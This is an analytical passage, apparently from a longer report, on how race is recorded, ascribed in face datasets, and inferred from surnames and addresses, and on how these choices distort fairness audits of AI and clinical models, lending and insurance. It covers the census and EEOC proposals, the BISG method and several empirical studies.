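Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups replied that the agency would lose its main way of spotting patterns that no single worker can see. Olson and Savage (2026) note in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* that the commission has used the forms to set its priorities and to inform some investigations. A count of workers by job category can't show why a company has few Black managers, but without it an investigator knows less about where to look. The proposal went to thirty days of public comment, and the commission does not appear to have given it final approval by early December 2026.

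The second proposal is about the census. In *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), published on 10 September, the Census Bureau argued that the constitutional purpose of the census is to divide seats in Congress among the states, and that this count "should be colorblind" and free of questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race". The bureau also said that a shorter form might persuade more people to answer. The same rule would leave most noncitizens without green cards out of the count used to allot seats, so many of the objections concern that exclusion.

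If the rule takes effect, the 2030 census will be the first not to ask about race, and it will not include the combined question that OMB adopted in 2024. The bureau could still ask about race in the American Community Survey and draw on records that other agencies hold.

Opponents doubt that the survey could fill the gap. It reaches only a sample of households, and the bureau uses the census to design and adjust its surveys. Twenty-six senators, including the Republican Lisa Murkowski, pointed out that the bureau wrote in its own filing that the change "deteriorates the accuracy" of statistics such as poverty and cancer rates (Office of Senator Angus King's *King, Colleagues Defend "Clear Meaning of the Constitution" From Proposed Census Change* (2026)). The loss of accuracy would be worst in small and rural areas. It would also affect AI audits that use BISG, a formula that estimates race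 from surname and address and needs census tables to do so.

MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation that relies on census data to bring voting rights cases, also objected, saying the rule would make Latinos less visible. The Insights Association, the market research industry's trade body, warned in *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) that the rule would "hobble" its members' work.

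The bureau extended the deadline for comments from 13 October to 2 November and received nearly 150,000. Most opposed the rule, though 45 House Republicans wrote in support, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). Commenters are not a random sample, so the total is better evidence of how strongly opponents feel than of public opinion. In mid-November the rule was still a proposal. According to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), the administration must send Congress its list of question topics by 1 April 2027, lawsuits are likely, and a new president could reverse the plan in 2029.

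Civil rights advocates also object that using government records would let officials decide people's race instead of asking them. Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, reports that the Census Bureau already combines records from several sources to determine race when it works with administrative data. The bureau has not said whether that system would replace people's own answers in 2030.

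## What do classifiers learn and miss when people are sorted into a few races?

Researchers usually build face datasets by collecting pictures from the web, without asking the people in them what race they are. Another person, or increasingly a program, assigns each face a race from a short list. Engineers then use these labels in fairness audits of face recognition and similar systems. The labels are ascribed, like those the Encarnación priests assigned, and auditors rarely have self-reports to compare them with.

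### How a photograph gets a race label

Most public face datasets used to consist largely of white people. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built *FairFace* to be more balanced, gathering 108,501 faces, mainly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They started from the US census categories, then separated Middle Eastern people from white people and split Asians into East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian. They treated Latino as a race that "can be judged from the facial appearance". They dropped Pacific Islanders and Native Americans because they found very few of either.

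Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, labelled each face. If two of them agreed, their answer became the label. If all three gave different answers, three more workers labelled the face, and Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded the image if those three also disagreed. They then trained a model on the labels, ran it on the same faces, and checked by hand every image where the model's prediction differed from the label.

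A vote like this removes careless answers. It also removes some faces that people honestly disagree about, and a face that splits the workers two to one gets the same label as a face they all agree on. The races in the finished dataset probably look more distinct than they did to the workers.

In *Racial Faces in-the-Wild* (2018), Wang, Deng and colleagues sorted photographs of celebrities into four races, using nationality for two and appearance for the other two. They identified Asians and Indians by the nationality listed in an online database. For Caucasians and Africans, they used Face++, a commercial program that estimates race from a face, and kept a person only if the program assigned most of their photographs to the same race. They checked some of its less confident estimates by hand.

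*Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) lists the five labels used in a third dataset, PATA, which has 4,934 face images. The table compares the three taxonomies and shows, for three people, the label in each that seems to fit best.

| | FairFace | Racial Faces in-the-Wild | PATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels available | White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern, Latino | Caucasian, African, Asian, Indian | Black, Caucasian, East Asian, Hispanic/Latino, Indian |
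| Man from the Philippines | Southeast Asian | Asian | No clear fit |
| Woman from Egypt | Middle Eastern | No clear fit | No clear fit |
| Tomás Romero, who ticked "Hispanic" and "American Indian" | Latino | No clear fit | Hispanic/Latino |

Egypt is in Africa, but "African" in the second dataset means Black. None of the three datasets has a label for Native Americans, so auditors can't use them to find out whether a system works badly for that group.

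### Does "white" mean the same thing in every dataset?

Khan and Fu (2021) reasoned in *One Label, One Billion Faces* that a classifier trained on a dataset learns the rules its annotators followed, even unwritten ones. They could therefore compare the rules behind different datasets by comparing the classifiers trained on them.

They used four datasets: FairFace, Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), BFW (20,000 photographs of only 800 people) and LAOFIW (about 10,000 faces). They reduced all four to the same categories (Black, white, Asian and South Asian), trained a separate classifier on 80 percent of each dataset, and tested every classifier on all four. Accuracy here means the share of faces for which the classifier's answer matched the dataset's own label.

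| Classifier trained on | Accuracy on the same dataset | Average accuracy on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 93.0% | 80.8% |

Guessing among four equally common categories would give 25 percent, so the datasets clearly have much in common. But on datasets it wasn't trained on, each classifier disagreed with the annotators about roughly one face in four or five. Agreement was lowest on FairFace, where the classifiers trained on BFW and LAOFIW matched the labels only 64 percent of the time.

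Khan and Fu tested whether the drop could be due to small samples, since a classifier trained on only 800 people may not have been trained on a face like the next one. They cut each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. If small samples fully explained the drop, these classifiers should have agreed less than the originals, because each had only a third of the data. They agreed more for three of the four datasets, all except LAOFIW.

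Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow conflicting rules, which seems right, but the effect is modest. On FairFace's images, classifiers trained on the same dataset had an average agreement of 0.60, compared with 0.55 for classifiers trained on different datasets. Much of the disagreement therefore appears even when the labels come from one source.

Agreement also depended on the category, averaging 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for white. The white faces in FairFace had the lowest score of any group in any dataset, 0.44. Some people got conflicting labels in picture after picture, while others got the same label nearly every time.

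To see who fell outside the categories, Khan and Fu collected photographs of eight ethnic groups by hand, choosing two from each region that were far apart.

| Ethnic group | Faces | Agreement among the four classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 34 | 0.96 |
| Icelandic | 27 | 0.94 |
| Gambian | 46 | 0.89 |
| Bengali | 47 | 0.70 |
| Ethiopian | 49 | 0.58 |
| Sardinian | 36 | 0.49 |
| Filipino | 32 | 0.47 |
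| Balochi | 27 | 0.35 |

The classifiers agreed least about the Baloch, who live next to Punjab, where Bhagat Singh Thind was born. Khan and Fu argue that the datasets contain stereotypes, and that the high agreement about Black faces comes from a narrow idea of who is Black. Most African Americans have ancestors from West or Central Africa, so a dataset full of American photographs would include many people who look Gambian and few who look Ethiopian.

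The samples are tiny, and two people picked the photographs. The distance between Koreans and Baloch is probably too large to be an accident, but the order of Ethiopians, Sardinians and Filipinos is not reliable.

### Newer models, much the same lists

Khan and Fu tested a kind of image classifier that engineers have since largely replaced with vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. Researchers still use short lists of racial labels. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025), an audit of how vision-language models associate faces with medical jobs, uses FairFace's seven labels. *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* (2025) uses only "black" and "white", because the existing dataset it uses has no other race labels.

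*Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports tests of several vision-language models on FairFace. All of them did badly on Latino and Southeast Asian faces. One model, MMaDA-MixCoT, labelled no face from either group correctly when the pictures were tightly cropped. It labelled 35 percent of the Latino faces Indian and 26 percent white. According to the paper, FairFace's labels record what annotators perceived, and both categories overlap visually with neighbouring ones. An error on a Latino face therefore means that the model's label differs from the one chosen by at least two crowd workers. How the person in the photograph would identify is unknown.

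Vision-language models now also produce the labels. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labels people in a huge collection of captioned web images. The researchers found seven million pictures whose captions contained words linked to a race or ethnicity, such as "India", and had three models classify each person. They kept a picture only if all three answers matched the caption. This should reduce errors, but it also discards Indians whom any of the models classifies as something else. Khan and Fu had warned about such cases, since many people in India's northeast look East Asian to outsiders. The models agreed with the captions much more often for some categories than for others, so the filter removed a larger share of some groups.

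The newest audits may use computer-generated faces, so there is no person to ask about their race. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to sort such faces into White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or Other, and compared its labels with those of two people on 300 images. Overall agreement was substantial, but for Hispanic faces Fleiss' kappa was only 0.463. Gemini tended to label faces "Hispanic" that the human raters had labeled "White". The audit also found that all three image generators produced too few Black faces compared with the population. That result is probably more reliable than any count of Hispanic faces, which would change with the rater.

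Some researchers no longer assign each face to a single group. *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) gives every face a score for each of four ethnicities, after finding noisy labels and faces that could belong to more than one group. This handles ambiguous faces better, but it still depends on someone's choice of four ethnicities.

### How a pooled error rate hides a subgroup

Even a correct label can hide a problem if the category is coarse. Suppose a program screens for a disease that 1,000 people in one racial group have. It misses 10 percent of the 900 who belong to one subgroup and 40 percent of the 100 who belong to another.

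To get the pooled miss rate, add up the misses and divide by the number of people. If n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the subgroups and e₁ and e₂ are their miss rates, then:

pooled rate = (n₁e₁ + n₂e₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

The same formula can be written as a weighted average, in which each subgroup's weight is its share of the people:

pooled rate = (share of subgroup 1 × e₁) + (share of subgroup 2 × e₂)

Here the program misses 90 of the 900 people in the larger subgroup (10 percent) and 40 of the 100 in the smaller one (40 percent), so its miss rate for the whole group is 13 percent. If the miss rate in another racial group is 12 percent, an auditor who compares the two groups sees a gap of one percentage point and will probably pass the program, even though the gap between the subgroups is 30 points.

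The pooled rate also depends on each subgroup's share of the group. At a clinic where the two subgroups are equally large, the same program would miss 25 percent. An auditor could conclude that the program had become worse, or that it worked worse at that clinic, even though its miss rate for each subgroup had not changed.

Engineers who try to improve the pooled rate have little reason to start with the smaller subgroup. Cutting the larger subgroup's miss rate from 10 to 5 percent prevents 45 misses, while cutting the smaller subgroup's rate from 40 to 10 percent prevents only 30.

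### Four races or 26 groups in a Boston emergency department

Beth Israel Deaconess, a hospital in Boston, lets patients describe themselves broadly ("Asian") or narrowly ("Asian - Chinese"). Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, used its records to find out how much the broad categories hide. They sorted 201,000 patients, who had made about 418,000 emergency visits, into four broad groups and 26 narrow ones.

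They trained models to predict three outcomes: whether the hospital would admit the patient, whether the patient would die in hospital or need intensive care within twelve hours, and whether a patient sent home would return within three days. They also tested two scoring rules that hospitals already use. For each score, they calculated false positive rates, false negative rates and two measures of how well it separated patients who had the outcome from those who didn't. They reshuffled the data 1,000 times to see how much the results varied by chance.

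Movva and colleagues made twelve comparisons for the trained models, one for each combination of three outcomes and four measures. In each, they compared how widely performance varied among the four broad groups with how widely it varied, on average, among the narrow groups inside them. The variation inside the broad groups was larger in nine of the twelve, and in some cases more than twice as large. Estimates for small groups are noisier, which alone could have produced this result. The researchers therefore repeated the comparisons with the broad groups cut down to the average size of the narrow ones, and the variation inside the broad groups was still larger in the same nine.

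However, their measure counts every narrow group equally, so the 586 Portuguese patients carry as much weight as the 117,403 who reported only that they were white. Most white and Black patients (92 and 83 percent) gave no narrower answer, and the researchers treated each of these two sets of patients as a narrow group. The study is good evidence that subgroups can differ a lot, but it doesn't show that predictions for a typical patient are much worse than the broad figures suggest.

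Brazilians were one of the groups whose results were not visible in the figures for broad racial categories. On one of the summary measures, the models did significantly worse for them than for white patients as a whole on all three outcomes. Brazilians were in the white group only because Movva and colleagues followed census guidelines, which not everybody accepts.

Movva and colleagues found no significant link between a group's size and how well the models predicted hospital admission or critical outcomes, although a lack of examples from small groups is a common explanation for such gaps. The groups also differed in how often they were admitted and in what illnesses they had. Hypothyroidism, for example, was nearly three times as common among Indian patients as among the other Asian patients. Nurses give each patient an urgency score from 1 to 5, and in three of the four broad groups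 the link between that score and a critical outcome varied from one narrow group to another, so the same score could mean different things for different patients.

A model can perform unequally across groups without being at fault. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that is the best possible for every subgroup will usually score differently across subgroups, because their data differ. One of the summary measures used by Movva and colleagues tends to be higher simply because an outcome is more common. An auditor can use a gap to decide where to look, but still has to find out what causes it.

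### Newer evidence from heart disease

Two larger studies have since tested PREVENT, a set of equations that the American Heart Association published in 2023. Doctors use them to estimate a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease from facts such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol. The equations do not use race.

Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, followed 542,848 members of a health system in Southern California for up to ten years and divided predicted risk by observed risk. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, studied 361,778 patients in Northern California and reported a calibration slope, which shows how much observed risk rises as predicted risk rises. The ideal value for both measures is 1, but a ratio above 1 means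 that predicted risk was too high, while a slope above 1 means that observed risk rose faster than predicted risk.

| Group | Predicted risk divided by observed risk, Au and colleagues (above 1 = prediction too high) | Calibration slope, Yan and colleagues (below 1 = prediction too high) |
|---|---|---|
| All Asian patients | 1.18 | 0.84 |
| South Asian (Asian Indian in the second study) | 1.08 | 0.99 |
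| Filipino | 1.06 | 0.77 |
| Japanese | 1.23 | 0.85 |
| Vietnamese | 1.23 | 0.86 |
| Chinese | 1.29 | 0.73 |
| Korean | 1.39 | 0.79 |

The equations rank patients from low to high risk well across Asian and Hispanic groups, which partly supports Yan and colleagues' conclusion that they work well in these groups. The size of the predicted risk is less reliable. In Southern California, the equations overestimated risk by 18 percent for Asian patients overall, but by 39 percent for Korean patients and only 6 percent for Filipino patients.

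Both studies support the finding from Boston that a broad category hides real variation, but they don't fully agree on which groups it hides. Predictions for Chinese patients were too high in both places and those for South Asians were close to right, but Filipinos had some of the most accurate predictions in the south and some of the least accurate in the north. The studies used different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement. Movva and colleagues also cautioned that their results for particular groups might not hold outside Boston.

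The Southern California figures also reveal a difference that the old federal category "Asian or Pacific Islander" would have hidden. For Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, the equations underestimated risk, with a ratio of 0.86. Asians had about ten times as many cardiovascular events in the study, and weighting the two groups' ratios by those events gives a combined ratio of about 1.15. A doctor who relied on the combined ratio would have wrongly concluded that the equations overestimated risk for Pacific Islanders.

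A classifier's accuracy may vary more between other groups of patients than between races. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) looked for subgroups in the data itself rather than in recorded categories. Accuracy in the 15 groups it found ranged from 0.61 to 0.92, and in 11 of them it differed significantly from accuracy for the other patients. The same was true of 8 of the 17 groups defined by recorded information such as race. Some of the range in accuracy may reflect how common the disease was in each group, which varied from 8 to 61 percent.

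### What small groups cost

The usual reply to all this is that finer groups contain fewer people, so their error rates are less certain. In the screening example, the smaller subgroup had 100 people and a miss rate of 40 percent. The standard formula for a 95 percent margin of error, where p is the rate and n the number of people, gives:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.096

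The margin is about 9.6 percentage points, so the range runs from roughly 30 to 50 percent. If many auditors each drew a sample of 100 and worked out a range this way, about 95 percent of the ranges would contain the true rate. The margin for the larger subgroup is 2 points. An auditor would need 400 people to halve the smaller subgroup's margin.

A range of 30 to 50 percent is wide, but all of it is far above the other subgroup's 10 percent. A hundred people are enough to detect a gap this large, but not a smaller one. If the program had missed 16 of the 100, the range would be about 9 to 23 percent, and the auditor couldn't rule out that both subgroups had the same rate.

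Pooling doesn't remove the uncertainty about the smaller subgroup. The pooled rate of 13 percent has a margin of only about 2 points, but neither subgroup's rate falls within the resulting range of roughly 11 to 15 percent.

The objection is stronger in practice than in this example, because a miss rate counts only people who have the condition. Movva and colleagues had 774 visits by Korean patients. About 6 percent of all visits ended in a critical outcome, so at that rate the Korean group would include only about 46 critical cases. Yan and colleagues had 861 Puerto Rican patients, 44 of whom developed cardiovascular disease. The calibration slope for that group was 0.95, which looks excellent, but the range was 0.54 to 1.36, so the equations might have greatly overestimated or greatly underestimated Puerto Ricans' risk.

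Auditors who test many groups will also find some gaps that are due to chance. Movva and colleagues made 312 comparisons between narrow and broad groups. At the usual threshold of 5 percent, about 16 would have looked significant even if there were no real differences. The researchers corrected for this by making every test much stricter, so a small group needed a larger gap for the difference to count as significant.

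Detailed ethnicity is often missing from the original data. In Southern California, 24 percent of Asian patients had not specified an ethnicity. Yan and colleagues merged every group with fewer than 200 patients into "other Asian" or "other Hispanic", and half of their Hispanic patients ended up in "other Hispanic".

Small groups are also a privacy risk. Movva and colleagues' data include 250 Cuban patients from a single hospital, and a table showing that one of them had a rare diagnosis might let an acquaintance identify that patient. The researchers left out any diagnosis code that appeared fewer than ten times in a narrow group. Some companies avoid giving individuals a race label. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system that instead uses BISG to give each member a probability of belonging to each of six groups.

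## What happens when race is inferred from names and addresses?

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, an American bank that offers car loans must not discriminate by race and generally may not ask applicants their race. The ban on asking makes it harder for a loan officer to use race against an applicant, but also harder for anyone to check later whether the bank discriminated. Mortgages are an exception because another law requires lenders to record and report applicants' race. For other loans, federal guidelines direct examiners to consider "surrogate" measures of race, according to Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*.

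Health insurers also lack race data on most of their members. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, attribute this to the cost of collecting it and to people's fear of discrimination. LinkedIn asks its members for their race, but only about 6 percent of its American members have answered, and they differ from those who haven't. So lenders, insurers and platforms that want to audit themselves often guess people's race, usually from surnames and addresses.

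### How the formula works

The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which researchers developed to study racial disparities in health care. It combines two census tables, one showing the racial makeup of each common surname and the other showing where the members of each race live:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of members of group r who live in area g. The denominator sums over every group r′, so that a person's probabilities add up to 1.

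Suppose that 30 percent of people with a certain surname are Black and 70 percent are white. Suppose also that an area is home to 4 in every 10,000 Black people in the country, but only 1 in every 10,000 white people. Only the ratio matters, so the calculation can use 4 and 1:

P(Black) = (0.3 × 4) / (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1) = 1.2 / 1.9 ≈ 0.63

The address raises the estimate from 30 to 63 percent. In an area with the opposite ratio, the same surname would give about 10 percent. An area can have a four-to-one ratio without being mostly Black. If the country had five times as many white people as Black people, the area would have four Black residents for every five white ones.

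A later version, BIFSG, also uses the first name. It multiplies each group's term by the share of that group with that name. If the person's first name is twice as common among Black people as among white people, the estimated chance that the person is Black rises to 2.4 / 3.1, or about 77 percent.

Multiplying the terms like this assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. That is often false, since relatives who share a surname may live near each other. The assumption is also less plausible for a coarse group such as "Asian", whose Korean and Vietnamese members have different surnames and may live in different neighbourhoods. In addition, the Census Bureau publishes figures only for surnames that occur at least 100 times, so people with rarer surnames get an estimate from their address alone (Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai, 2026, *ℓBISG*).

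An auditor must still decide how to use these probabilities, and the choice can change an audit's result a great deal. The auditor can label each person with their most likely race, or do so only when that race's probability passes a threshold, such as 80 percent, and drop everyone else. The auditor can also keep the probabilities, so that the person in the example counts as 0.63 of a Black applicant and 0.37 of a white one.

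### A test on car insurance prices

North Carolina's voter register records names, addresses and self-reported race, so race inferred from names and addresses can be checked against it. In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, published in March 2026, Xin, Hooker and Huang linked 1.85 million registered voters to car insurance prices. They had no actual insurance bills, so they gave each voter the average monthly premium for a driver of the same age group and gender in the same ZIP code, with a clean record, good credit, minimum cover and a 2017 Honda Accord. Racial gaps in these premiums can therefore come only from differences in ZIP code, age group and gender.

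The researchers labelled every voter with the most likely race according to BIFSG. Of 433,825 voters who had reported being Black, the program labelled 280,480 Black (65 percent) and 140,072 white (32 percent). The paper's accuracy figures, 74 percent for the Black label and 86 percent for the white one, are instead the percentages of people given each label who had reported that race. The program did worst with "Others", which included American Indians and people of two or more races, labelling only 13 percent of them correctly.

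The next table compares each group's average premium with that of white voters. The premiums are monthly, so the differences are presumably in dollars a month.

| Group | Gap using reported race | Gap if mislabelling only mixed the groups | Gap using inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Others | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

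Inferring race made the Black-white gap 29 percent too large and the Asian and Hispanic gaps too small. Adjusting for age and gender brought the Asian and Hispanic gaps close to the correct figures, but the Black-white gap was still 28 percent too large (3.26 instead of 2.55). Also adjusting for local income, poverty and unemployment reduced both the inferred and the correct Black-white gaps, but did not bring them closer together in relative terms.

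Two mechanisms pull these results in opposite directions. One is mixing. The average for a label is a weighted average of the groups that the label covers:

average for label j = Σ (share of people labelled j who reported race k) × (average for race k)

The people labelled Black included 82,036 who had reported being white. If everyone had the average premium for their reported race, the people labelled Black would pay 2.08 more than self-reported white voters, instead of 2.66. The people labelled white would pay 0.37 more than self-reported white voters, because so many Black voters were among them. The gap between the two labelled groups would be 2.08 − 0.37 = 1.71. White people have the lowest premiums in these data and are the largest group, so mixing people of different reported races under the same label shrinks every gap.

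The other mechanism depends on the neighbourhood, because BIFSG relies partly on addresses and so tends to assign people to whichever race is common locally. For every 100 Black voters a ZIP code had beyond what statewide proportions would predict, the program's count of Black voters minus the actual number rose by about 22. The program tends to miss Black voters in mostly white areas and to label white voters in mostly Black areas as Black. Premiums are also higher in ZIP codes where more Black people live. The group labelled Black therefore leaves out some Black people with lower premiums and includes some white people with higher ones, which widens the measured gap in premiums.

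In this study, the neighbourhood effect doubled the gap that mixing alone would have produced. The effect might be weaker in real bills, which also depend on driving records, credit scores and cars. The study's averages leave out these factors, so location affects them more than it would affect an actual insurer's prices.

Chasalow and colleagues prove that mixing always shrinks a gap within a single area, provided that surnames affect the outcome only through race. If 10 percent of the people labelled white in an area are Black and 20 percent of those labelled Black are white, the measured gap will be 30 percent too small. Their result is consistent with the North Carolina figures, because the widening there comes from comparing people across areas.

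### What names and addresses cannot settle

Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two areas. In Eastside, 90 applicants are Black and 10 are white, and the lender approves 40 of them. In Westside, 10 are Black and 90 are white, and it approves 60. The lender's files show where each applicant lives and whether they were approved, but not their race. The census shows the racial makeup of each area, but not who was approved.

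| Method | What has to be true for it to be right | Black approval rate | White approval rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight people by probability | Within each area, both races do equally well | 42% | 58% | 16 points |
| Label people by their area's majority | The labelling errors happen to cancel out | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Fit a line to the probabilities | Each race does equally well in both areas | 37.5% | 62.5% | 25 points |
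| Assume nothing | Nothing further | 30% to 50% | 50% to 70% | 0 to 40 points |

The last row comes from counting the possible approvals. Eastside has only 10 white applicants, so at least 30 of its 40 approvals, and possibly all of them, went to Black applicants. In Westside, the lender could have approved from none to all 10 of the Black applicants. In total, between 30 and 50 of the 100 Black applicants got loans. Although addresses predict race correctly 90 percent of the time in this example, the lender could have approved both races at the same rate or approved white applicants more than twice as often.

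Kallus and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Unless the proxies perfectly predict either race or the outcome, more than one gap will fit the same data, however many applicants there are. Their method calculates the narrowest range that must contain the true gap. They tested it on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income as proxies and self-reported race to find the true gap. All the ranges contained the true gap, but they were wide and included zero. Public mortgage data omit surnames, so they couldn't test BISG, which should do better. In a second test, on patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, genetic markers predicted race well enough to give narrow ranges.

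An auditor who wants a single number has to add an assumption. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, worked out how wrong the number can be when the assumption fails. For the method that weights people by probability, the error in a group's approval rate is:

estimated rate − true rate = −(average covariance of group membership and approval among people with the same proxies) / (group's share of applicants)

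Covariance is positive when members of the group get more approvals than others with the same surname and address. If white applicants do better than their Black neighbours, the method understates the white rate and overstates the Black rate, so the gap looks smaller than it is. This is a serious weakness in an audit, because unequal treatment of similar neighbours is one of the main things auditors look for.

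Labelling people with their most likely race can instead overstate the gap between groups. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a lender approves everyone in a rich area that is 70 percent white and nobody in a poor area that is 70 percent Black. (They call the groups "advantaged" and "disadvantaged".) The true approval rates are 70 percent for white people and 30 percent for Black people. If an auditor labels everyone in the rich area white and everyone in the poor area Black, the rates become 100 and 0 percent. Weighting by probability gives the correct gap of 40 points here, because the lender treats everyone in the same area alike.

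They found the same pattern in about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using only the census makeup of each applicant's neighbourhood. Assigning racial labels to applicants exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while using probabilities understated them. Raising the probability threshold for a label from 50 to 90 percent made the exaggeration worse and increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5 to 63 percent. An auditor cannot determine from the data which threshold to use.

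The size of the areas used to infer race can also change the measured accuracy gap between groups. In *Mind the Gaps*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a model that predicts where 4.9 million phone users in Texas will go next. Without the users' names, they estimated race from the census makeup of each user's home area and assumed that the model was equally accurate for everyone there. By this estimate, with areas the size of ZIP codes, the model was right for 39.0 percent of white users and 33.5 percent of Black users. With counties, the figures were 38.3 and 35.1 percent. The gap shrank from 5.5 to 3.2 percentage points, although the model's predictions were the same.

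Some statisticians think it is better to assume that lenders treat people of the same race alike whatever their surnames. An auditor can then compare applicants whose surnames make them more or less likely to be Black and extend the trend to probabilities of 0 and 100 percent. This is the "fit a line" method in the table, with surnames instead of areas. Fisher and colleagues, who work for the software vendor Stratyfy, tried it on partly simulated data based on 2023 mortgage applications in Los Angeles. They also matched the race probabilities to applicants' incomes. The typical error in the ratio of Black to white approval rates fell from 10.6 to 2.2 percentage points.

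That is a large improvement, but it depends on the assumption that surnames are related to approval only through race. The assumption could fail for a broad category such as "Asian", because surnames also distinguish Korean from Vietnamese applicants, whose incomes may differ. An auditor without self-reported race data can't check this directly.

### Regulators, insurers and platforms

In December 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Justice Department reached a $98 million settlement with Ally, a large car lender, over higher prices for minority borrowers. Ally's files didn't record race, so the CFPB estimated it with BISG. Similar cases against Honda, Fifth Third Bank and Toyota followed by early 2016. Republican staff in the House of Representatives attacked the method in a report with "junk science" in its title.

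The critics had some evidence. A 2014 study by Baines and Courchane found that BISG exaggerated racial gaps in mortgage data, where its estimates could be checked. A lending trade association had commissioned the study, but Zhang later reported the same tendency. BISG can also understate gaps. Fisher and colleagues cite work by Greenwald and colleagues on small-business loans, in which BISG probabilities gave an approval gap of 1.4 points and probabilities based on photographs gave 2.3. Neither figure used self-reported race, so the comparison is stronger evidence that the two methods disagree than of which one is right.

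The CFPB explained in 2014 how it calculated the probabilities, but not how it used them to measure disparity. Estimates based on labels and estimates based on probabilities tend to err in opposite directions, so outsiders can't tell from the published method whether Ally's measured gap was too large or too small. Even if the gap was exaggerated, there could still have been discrimination.

Insurance regulators have since considered making companies test themselves. Colorado passed a law in 2021 against unfair discrimination through outside consumer data and algorithms. A draft regulation of September 2023 would have had life insurers run a test every year:

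- Infer each applicant's race with BIFSG.
- Compare approvals and premiums by inferred race, adjusting for age, gender, tobacco use and the type and size of policy.
- If a gap is statistically significant and exceeds a set size, find out which data contributed to it.

The North Carolina results suggest that such a test could flag an insurer whose gap would fall below the limit if measured with reported race, or miss one whose gap would exceed it. The error could differ considerably in size for life insurance, because its prices may depend less on location than car insurance prices do.

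In June 2024 an insurance trade group proposed an alternative that would allow other methods of inferring race and adjust for the model's own output. The second change could matter more than any error in BIFSG. If a model gives Black applicants worse scores and the insurer sets prices strictly by score, adjusting for the score removes the racial gap in prices from the results, even if the score itself is unfair.

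New York's insurance regulator took a looser approach in Circular Letter No. 7, issued in July 2024. The regulator encourages insurers to measure disparities but doesn't expect them to collect more data on race. Insurers may use the data they already have or racial status "reasonably inferred using accepted statistical methodologies".

In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (June 2026), LinkedIn describes a system that avoids giving any member a racial label. One team holds the race probabilities, and another holds the results of the ranking system under test. Both encrypt their data before exchanging them, so the first team can add up the results, weighted by probability, without reading them. LinkedIn decrypts only the group figures and deletes the data on individual members. Where members have stated their race, the system randomly changes about 5 percent of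 the answers so that nobody can be sure what any one member answered.

LinkedIn tested two ranking systems and found no statistically significant racial disparity in either. One test compared Black, Hispanic and Native American members with everyone else, so it could have missed a problem that affected only one of the three groups. The other compared six groups and looked for uncertainty ranges that didn't overlap, which is a strict standard because ranges can overlap even when the difference between groups is significant. The testing method also weights people by their estimated probability of belonging to each group, which can hide unequal treatment of neighbours. Encryption protects members' privacy but doesn't correct these errors.

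### Group totals and individual guesses

Defenders of inference argue that an audit needs good figures for groups and can get them without knowing any individual's race. Chasalow and colleagues tested this on Florida's voter register, which records self-reported race. When they labelled each voter with the most likely race, the white share of the electorate came out 5.8 percentage points too high and the Black share 2.2 points too low. When they averaged the probabilities across voters instead, the white share was 1.4 points too low and the Black share 0.8 points too low. Across five groups, the average error fell from 2.3 points to 1.0.

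Probabilities work better than single labels because they keep the uncertainty. If 100 people each have a 63 percent chance of being Black, labelling them all Black will probably miscount about 37 of them. Adding up the probabilities gives 63 Black people, which should be nearly right if the estimates are sound, although nobody knows which 63. The main difference from Walter Plecker's surname lists in Virginia is that officials used those lists against particular people, while an error in a group total doesn't stop anybody from marrying or getting a loan.

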